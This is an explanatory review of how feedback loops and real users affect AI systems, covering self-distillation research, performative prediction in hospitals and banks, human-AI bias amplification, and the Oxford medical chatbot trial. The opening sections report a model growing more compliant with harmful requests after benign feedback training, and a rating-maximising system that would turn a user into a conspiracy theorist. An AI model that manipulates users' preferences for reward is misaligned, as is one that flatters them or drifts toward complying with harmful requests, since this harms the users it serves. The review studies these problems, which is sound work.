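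Well-meant feedback can also do harm because of how training uses it. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) studied a method that trains a model to respond as it would have if it had seen a user's comment in advance, then repeats the process with the updated model. Simulated users praised the model for refusing 20 harmful requests, but the share of a separate set of harmful requests it complied with rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

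The simulated users' preferences are unlikely to explain this result, because the unrelated comment "I like Owls" had a similar effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from the point in training when the model's combined score on two safety tests was worst, so the figures are close to a worst case. They still show that a developer cannot judge whether this kind of training is safe just by checking that users' comments are harmless.

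### When users' preferences change

All these methods treat a user's preferences as something for the AI to discover and satisfy, but the AI can also change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first one −100. After seeing it, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one +100. If showing him nothing earns zero, showing him H conspiracy theories in a row earns

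−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This total is positive once H reaches three. A system that maximises Bob's ratings over three or more steps would therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. All of Bob's ratings are honest, so measuring his opinions more accurately would not solve the problem.

The developer has to decide which of Bob's preferences should count. Recommender systems, which choose what people see next, generally use his preferences at each moment, and this leads to the result above. Standard chatbot training is closer to using his preferences at the end, because people rate a reply after it may have influenced them. The system can then benefit from changing Bob's preferences even in a single step.

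Using only Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but a therapy chatbot that followed a patient's original preferences could keep supporting unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have outgrown. A more cautious rule is for the AI to act only in ways that both the earlier and the later Bob would prefer to it doing nothing. This prevents harm by either Bob's standards, but it often leaves the AI unable to do anything. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

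Counting ratings over a longer period does not reliably help either. A system rewarded only for the next click may show people misleading headlines, and counting their later disappointment as well discourages this. In Bob's case a longer period makes things worse, because changing him increases the system's reward only if the reward covers several steps. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should therefore reduce flattery that users come to regret, but it could reward flattery that permanently changes what they want.

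Some influence is welcome, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to change how they think. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could equally describe a change that most people would consider good, so a developer cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the influence is acceptable and has to make a moral judgement. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having settled which influence is acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple and do not measure how much chatbots change what real users want.

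Asking people again later would catch some of the harm. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But a later survey would miss a change like Bob's, because he would say he was satisfied.

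## What happens when people's actions change the outcomes an AI predicts?

People's reactions can change other training data besides ratings. Many AI systems in hospitals, banks and schools predict an event, and people act on the prediction in ways that make the event more or less likely. The records show what happened after people acted, and developers use those records to judge the model and train the next one.

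Take an invented hospital model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. One group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. The model correctly puts their untreated risk at 40% and flags them. Two hospitals use the model, and their staff differ only in how often they act on its alerts:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that staff act on | 90% | 30% |
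| Recorded rate of deterioration | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31% |
| Prediction after retraining on these records | 13% | 31% |
| Alerts after retraining, if the threshold is 25% | Stop | Continue |
| Rate of deterioration after retraining | 40% | 31% |

A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. By that standard, the original model looks much worse in Hospital A, where it has done more good. Retraining it there switches off the alerts for these patients, and 270 more of every 1,000 deteriorate. Retraining switches off the alerts wherever staff act on more than half of them, because the recorded rate then falls below 25%. The next retraining would use records of untreated patients, so the alerts would return, and the one after that would switch them off again.

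A prediction is self-defeating if people's response to it makes it less likely to come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and prevent the drop, the model seems to have exaggerated the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently staff follow a model's recommendations, because when staff follow them closely, apparent inaccuracy can be a sign of success. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such records can remove useful signals.

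Hospital A could avoid the mistake by recording who received treatment. Of 1,000 flagged patients, 900 would be treated and 90 of them would deteriorate, as would 40 of the 100 left untreated. A model trained on the two groups separately would still predict a 40% risk without treatment. But if staff ignored alerts mainly for patients who looked well, the untreated group would be healthier than the rest and the estimate would be too low. When staff act on more alerts, there are also fewer untreated patients to learn from. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a general trade-off of this kind between changing the world and learning from it.

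### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A prediction is self-fulfilling when people's response to it makes it more likely to come true. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a form of life support that does the work of the lungs. Suppose doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model predicts a 9% chance for a transplant patient with severe lung failure. The patient does not get ECMO and dies. A model retrained on such deaths might predict a 0% chance for the next similar patient. If ECMO improved in the meantime, nobody would find out whether it could now save these patients.

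van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a standard accuracy test can miss this harm. In their example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It keeps the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most.

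Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months whether or not they receive radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from others is the AUC, the chance that it gives a random survivor a better outlook than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. The AUC was 0.60 when everyone received radiotherapy. It rises to 0.71 under the new policy because the 20 extra deaths are all among patients whom the model had expected to do worse.

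A rising AUC can also be good news. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change means when a model divides patients into two groups and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Who gets treatment now | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
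| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that, under these conditions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not been useful. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whose outcomes did not depend on it. A useful model should therefore lose calibration. If nothing else changed, the direction of the error would show whether the model helped or harmed patients, who would do better than predicted in Hospital A and worse than predicted in the radiotherapy example. In practice, the mix of patients and other treatments also change, so van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives the model to only some caregivers and compares outcomes for the two groups' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues, who include van Amsterdam,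 agree but warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

This work uses proofs and simulations, not patient data. In the simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment helped patients on average, and some of these models raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The simulations show that ordinary treatment effects can produce the problem, but not how many hospital models have it. The conditions for it exist in small cell lung cancer care, where doctors use prognostic scores specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

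### When does retraining settle?

Retraining would correct neither example. In Hospital A the alerts would switch on and off, while in the radiotherapy example retraining would confirm the harmful policy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a theory that covers both. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, they come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on the deployed model, where θ stands for the model's settings. Retraining chooses new settings that would have made the smallest average error on the data produced under the old ones:

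θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

Here Z is a case, ℓ is the error (or "loss") on that case and t counts the rounds of retraining. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is measured on the data it would itself produce.

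The stable and optimal predictions can differ. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, and 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default if predictions had no effect. The bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, so for each percentage point its prediction is above or below 50%, the actual default rate moves a tenth of a point in the same direction. If it predicts 70% for the riskier group, 72% default. Retraining on that result raises the prediction to 72%, and further retraining settles at about 72.2%, which is the stable prediction. The optimal prediction is 75%, although only 72.5% then default. It has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2000 instead of 0.2006) because it makes borrowers' behaviour more predictable. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error, and here the optimal model causes more defaults in the riskier group than the stable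 one does.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model.
- β, the smoothness, is the most that the slope of the error can change for each unit of change in the data or the model.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature that the error has as the model's settings change. A high γ means that the error rises steeply as the model moves away from the best settings.

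Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the model converges if this factor is below 1. If the factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its original size. For a model that predicts a single average and minimises squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition means that a one-point change in the prediction must move the outcome by less than one point. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

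Hospital A's alert breaks the condition because staff respond to a threshold, so moving the prediction from 24.9% to 25.1% changes the recorded rate by 27 points. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between two predictions forever and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such thresholds are common in medicine and education. They prove that a developer can still reach stability, however people respond, by choosing at random among several models. The models can come from any "no-regret" learning method, one whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures that need few deployments, since deploying a new model often takes far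 more resources than collecting data.

For Hospital A, a stable mixture would combine models that predict just above and just below 25%. It would flag these patients about 56% of the time, and 25% of them would deteriorate (0.56 × 13% + 0.44 × 40%). That is nearly twice the rate under the original model, which always flagged them. The radiotherapy policy is also stable, because the retrained model would predict that even fewer patients with fast-growing tumours will survive. The developer has no reason to change a stable model, but such a model is not necessarily good for patients.

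### When people's responses drift

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. This may not hold in a hospital, where staff may tire of alerts. If the share they act on in Hospital A fell from 90% to 30%, the recorded rate would rise from 13% to 31%, closer to the original prediction of 40%. The model would seem better calibrated because staff were acting on fewer of its alerts.

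Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes that have nothing to do with the model. In round t, the data come from

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t

where P_t is the outside influence, such as a new policy or a change of season, and α_t is its share of the data. The stable model now moves from round to round, and retraining has to chase it. Because the outside data do not react to the model, they also weaken the feedback, so retraining can cope with a higher ε. The limit becomes γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest share in any round.

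How well retraining keeps up depends on how fast the stable model drifts. Let r be the fraction of the gap between the current model and the stable model that remains after each round, and Δ the distance the stable model moves between rounds. Lee and Zrnic's result implies that the gap settles at no more than Δ/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, a drift of two points a round leaves the model up to four points behind, and a drift of ten points leaves it up to 20 behind. Similarly, in a simulation with credit data from 30,000 people, a larger share of outside influence made the stable model harder to follow when that influence jumped at random, and easier to follow when it stayed fixed.

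This result covers changes in the patients better than changes in the staff, because Lee and Zrnic keep fixed the rule by which people respond to the model (D). Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on every model used so far, so it could cover staff who lost trust in an earlier version. A hospital can't learn from either result how quickly its staff's responses are changing. It would have to track how often they act on alerts.

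### AI that amplifies human bias

People can also change the data through their judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people on how a slight bias passes from people to an AI and back. First, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second each, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled 65.3% of new groups "more sad".

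The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a three-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the pictures don't help predict the label and 53% of labels are "sad", always answering "sad" is the most accurate strategy. A developer could therefore get a heavily biased model from slightly biased people if those people often disagree or guess.

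Another 50 people then did the task with this AI. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could change theirs. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched 32.7% of the time. Their first answers also changed, although they gave these before seeing the AI's answer for that group of faces. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI and 56.3% of the time while working with it, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. The rate rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

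When people passed their judgements to other people, the last group showed no significant increase in bias. That comparison alone does not prove that people resist a biased human, because the human advisers answered "more sad" only about 55% of the time and so were less biased than the AI. In two further groups, people who saw the AI's answers but believed they came from a person reached 55.3% in the last block, and people who saw human answers labelled as AI reached 54.6%. The AI's stronger bias and people's readiness to learn from something called AI both seem to have contributed to the increase seen with the AI.

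In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. After working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot measured equal influence from both algorithms.

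The third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for a photo of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The share who chose the white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2% after they saw these images. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

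Glickman and Sharot repeated the dot and image experiments with similar results. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) provide independent support in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. In four experiments, they asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with supposed AI advice. Stereotypical advice made participants' choices more stereotyped, and advice that contradicted gender stereotypes eliminated and even reversed their initial bias. However, participants could see the advice as they answered, so the experiments tested its immediate influence rather than a lasting habit.

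In the experiment by Vicente and colleagues, medical students kept making an AI's errors after they stopped using it. Vicente and Matute found that a warning can weaken this effect (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 2026). People who classified invented tissue samples picked up less of an AI's bias if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time.

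Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, has found that experiments in this field are often too small, seldom preregistered and rarely accompanied by open data. Collins advises disbelieving new effects until independent, preregistered replications confirm them. The post does not discuss Glickman and Sharot, whose effect on the face task was large for groups of 50. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasts, and in the face experiment they did not train a new AI on the last group's answers. The experiment therefore covered only one round of the feedback loop, and the bias might have grown, levelled off or faded in a second round.

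People may also dampen a feedback loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which networks of AIs that revised one another's stories lost diversity, while mixed networks of people and AIs balanced creativity and diversity better. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions became less polarised in mixed networks. The bias also shrank with practice in Glickman and Sharot's first group, from 56.7% "more sad" in the first block to 51.9% in the later ones.

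### Which loops have researchers seen in use?

The best evidence of a complete loop in a real product comes from chatbots and coding agents, whose developers trained them on users' reactions and then measured how users reacted to the new version. Researchers studying predictions that change outcomes have mostly observed single steps of such a loop. Farina and Perdomo cite data from Wisconsin public schools, which often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Students just below the cut-off were more likely to graduate than students just above it. This is evidence that predictions in real use were self-defeating, but it doesn't show that a model got worse when retrained on the results.

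There is less evidence that professionals absorb an AI's judgement at work. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. If so, the clinicians' later decisions would no longer be an independent standard for judging the model.

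The rest is theory, simulation or laboratory work. The alternating alerts and the harmful radiotherapy policy are worked examples, and the loop in which bias passes from people to AI and back was found in online experiments. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender system whose decisions raise or lower the chance of an outcome by 20%. The system was retrained on these changed outcomes, and after about 10,000 steps its predictions settled roughly 0.2 away from people's underlying tendencies. The size of that error depends on the researchers' choice of 20%, so it is weak evidence about any real platform.

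The lack of documented medical cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because routine accuracy checks cannot distinguish a failing model from a successful one. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses a direct test: withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients and checking its predictions on them. This is ethically questionable because patients may be at risk without a tool that has become part of standard care. In Hospital A, withholding alerts for 100 of these patients would give an unbiased estimate of their untreated risk, but about 27 more of them would deteriorate.

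## Why do AI systems that pass their tests do worse with real users?

Developers run most of their tests on an AI without users, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each question normally contains all the facts the AI needs, and nobody has to act on the reply. Real users have to decide what to mention, put it into words, interpret the reply and choose what to do. The AI's accuracy (p) in the joint accuracy formula therefore depends partly on its users, and a benchmark can overestimate it.

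### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured this gap in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life and agreed on the best next step for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

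Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a next step and named the conditions they thought relevant. Their answer on conditions counted as right if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions.

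| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition: chatbot, during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition: participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Best next step: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Best next step: participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

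On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using chatbots were significantly worse than the control group at naming one, though the paper's summary describes them only as no better. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that it did so in up to about 48% of cases. The groups did about equally well at choosing the next step, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

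The comparison with the models alone probably exaggerates how much went wrong in the conversations. The models alone received a complete description written by doctors, which no real patient would type. A model that listed many conditions also had more chances of a match than the participants, who listed 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group has neither problem, and it shows no sign that the chatbots helped.

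### Where the information went missing

In 100 typical cases, the models alone would name a relevant condition in about 95. When participants used the chatbots, the chatbots named one in about 69 of 100 conversations, and participants included one in fewer than 35 of their final answers. The larger drop therefore came between the chatbots' suggestions and the participants' final answers.

Part of the loss described earlier came from information that people left out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, even though the full description was on the screen. A patient who has to work out which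 symptoms matter could leave out even more.

Small differences between messages could also change the advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other participant to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important medical clue, so the messages differed in more than wording. But the symptoms both participants reported can also be signs of meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

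The chatbots made mistakes too. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK.

The later loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users tended to name the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. These differences between models may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to judge a chatbot only by what it writes.

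*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what is lost before a patient's problem reaches the AI as a clear question. Doctors deal with this loss by questioning the patient. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. That diagnosis matched the final one in 66 cases. A benchmark that starts with a complete case doesn't test whether the AI can get this information from a patient.

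### Benchmarks and simulated patients did not predict the failures

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted users' poor results. They tested the models on 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Benchmark scores were also largely unrelated to which scenarios people found hard.

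The researchers then replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best next step 57.3% of the time, well above the human figures. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best next step or none did.

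The simulation overestimated how well people would do, and it was also a poor guide to which scenarios they would have trouble with. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on next steps in one scenario than in another, real people scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores showed no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so a moderate relationship is possible, but a developer could not have relied on the simulation to find the dangerous scenarios.

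### Have newer chatbots closed the gap?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and the models it tested are now far behind the best. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether people using them would do better. Some later studies test parts of this question, but none of those discussed below repeats the Oxford comparison with a leading model of late 2026.

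*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real symptoms, tested whether a chatbot should interview its users. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model only slightly newer than those in the Oxford trial. One version let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the other four questioned them before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Those four were on average 27.57% more accurate. A standard set of medical questions did about as well as questions the chatbot chose itself (77.5% and 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance), so whether the chatbot asks questions seems to matter more than exactly which ones it asks.

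This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out. The study scored only the chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether users then make better decisions. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional to compare with the list. Some of them may have seen a doctor before the chat, and so could have described their symptoms in a more informed way than most patients.

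People also seem willing to answer questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared a chatbot that asks for context with the ordinary version of the same model. They preferred the one that asks, including for its efficiency. People's preferences are a poor measure of accuracy, but this result suggests users would not abandon a chatbot just because it asked them questions.

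In another study, physicians watched every conversation between a chatbot and clinic patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians corrected or supplemented up to six conversations but never had to end one for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether patients were better off. Its 98 patients were also too few to rule out a serious problem in up to 3% of conversations.

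Newer models are not always better at this task, even when tested without users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases, ten times each. Each version had to choose between emergency care, other professional care and self-care. The best version, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Accuracy did not improve overall with newer versions, although reasoning models got better at recognising when self-care was enough. Better scores on general medical benchmarks may therefore not mean better advice about what kind of care to seek.

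### How consistent are the best models now?

The headache example raises the question of whether today's models still give different answers to similar questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture or following a rule about letters. The tasks form 136 families of four. Tasks in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

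The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four versions of a task right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Models with similar single-try scores can differ greatly on it. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

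Some drop is inevitable, since there are more chances to fail in 16 tries than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random, its 97.8% accuracy on single tries would have given it about a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of getting all 16 right. Its actual score was 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in particular versions, which makes them harder to find by repeating the same question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors in only one of the four versions. A developer who tested just one version of such a family, chosen at random, would miss the problem three times out of four.

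Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their test is harder for models than typical questions, and these figures don't measure how often a chatbot fails in everyday use. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The nine best models got everything right 83% to 97% of the time on families with text alone, and 64% to 89% of the time on families with pictures. The test did not cover medical questions, but if the pattern holds for them, a patient who types a description faces a smaller risk than one who uploads a photograph.

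In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made this one different. A medical chatbot would make the same kind of error if it missed the one warning sign that distinguished a patient's symptoms from those of a common illness.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated users let a developer run thousands of conversations overnight without putting anyone at risk. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 real people with 31 user simulators on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The tasks came from a benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer. The people played the customer instead, with the same AI agent.

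The simulators made the agent's work too easy. They were polite, wrote in similar styles, and seldom seemed unsure of what they wanted. They gave their details all at once, while people revealed them gradually. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change their approach quietly instead of complaining as a person would have. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's overall ratings by 18% of the scale.

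Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover how customers behave, one how they rate the agent, and one how often the agent succeeds with them. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap between simulators and people was much smaller for the agent's success than for style. At a given level of difficulty, the agent's success rate with simulators based on the main general-purpose models differed from its rate with people by about 10 to 17 percentage points on average, compared with about 8 between groups of people. A simulator can therefore sound unlike a customer and still give a fair estimate of how often an agent completes a simple booking. Medical conversations depend more on what the user leaves out, so simulators may do worse there, as they did in the Oxford trial.

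Training a model to imitate people has not solved the problem so far. Four simulators that researchers had trained to act as users or to sound human scored only 47 to 67. Their small size does not explain the result, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of about the same size, scored 69.5. Training on conversations from the task itself might work better. Zhou and colleagues also cite work in which simulators with a profile of the user agreed more closely with people's evaluations.

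Making one simulator more realistic would not account for the differences between users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with the whole range of real users' behaviour in coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some common behaviours and produced others that real users did not show. Pairing simulators with different strengths is a first step toward closing this gap. The gap also matters for training, because developers train assistants on simulated conversations, a practice that *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines. An assistant trained only on conversations with clear and patient users may not learn to ask a vague user for more details.

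Developers can also make a simulated user difficult on purpose. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) keeps a patient's medical facts the same and changes how the patient presents them. In its example, when a patient with heart failure mentions the important details, the model asks good questions and reaches the right diagnosis. If the patient is vague or misleading, the model asks generic questions and misses the diagnosis. This method can reveal a weakness with few resources, but the developer has to think of the difficult behaviour first, and the result does not show how many real patients behave that way.

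### Why small groups escape tests

A trial with real people avoids these problems but can still miss harm to a small group. Suppose that 1% of users share a trait that makes a chatbot dangerous for them. A trial of 1,298 people that mirrors the population would include about 13 of them. If the true rate of harm in this group is r, the chance that a trial with n members of the group sees no harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

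r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 13, this is about 21%. So if none of the 13 came to harm, the researchers could not rule out that the chatbot harms one in five people like them.

| Group's share of users | Members among 1,298 participants | Highest rate of harm compatible with seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,298 | 0.23% |
| 10% | 130 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 13 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 95% |

The real situation is worse, because the Oxford trial divided its participants among three chatbots and a control group. A group making up 1% of participants would have about three members using each chatbot, and seeing no harm among three people is compatible with a harm rate as high as 63%. The overall result would not reveal the problem either, because a chatbot that harmed 20% of that group and nobody else would harm only 0.2% of users.

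Some of the most vulnerable groups are even smaller. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a trial of 1,298 people would have about a 40% chance of including no one with these signs. The Oxford trial also required participants to speak English, so it could not measure what happens to users who don't.

People also come to harm without AI, so researchers usually want to compare harm with and without it, which is a stronger result than seeing no harm. Suppose 5% of a group would normally make a dangerous decision and a chatbot doubles that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 435 group members with the chatbot and 435 without it. If only 1% of people belong to the group, ordinary recruitment would require about 87,000 participants to find that many. Recruiting the group directly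 would require only 870, but the researchers would have to know in advance which trait to look for.

### What each kind of test can detect

| Test | Can detect | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Gaps in knowledge, and inconsistent answers if it repeats and varies the questions | Anything that depends on what users say or do |
| Simulated users | Failures that develop over a conversation, and responses to rare kinds of user that the developer has thought of | Behaviour the simulator does not reproduce, and what people finally decide |
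| Human trial | Whether people do better with the AI than without it, and where conversations go wrong | Rare harms, small groups and slow changes in behaviour |
| Staged release | Rarer harms, changes over time and users nobody thought of | Harms that nobody recognises or reports |

If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a clear and cooperative simulated patient, the developer has good reason to fix it before testing it with real people. But a chatbot that gives the simulated patient good advice may still fail with a real one. *MedRoundsQA* therefore recommends running interactive benchmarks before human studies, which cost much more. The Oxford results are a reason to run the human studies as well.

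Adam Mahdi, one of the Oxford trial's senior researchers, compares testing with diverse, real users to the clinical trials that new medicines need (University of Oxford, 2026). The comparison is fair in that both can measure whether people are better off. But a medicine stays the same for years, while an AI model can be replaced within months. The Oxford trial's results appeared about 16 months after its last conversation, and Kelly and colleagues could not test one of the models they had used to write their questions because Google had replaced it within months. Developers could repeat a small trial for each major update and reserve larger trials for changes in how the chatbot deals with users. To measure over-reliance, a trial also needs cases in which the AI is wrong, as in the experiment that showed nurses predictions of varying quality.

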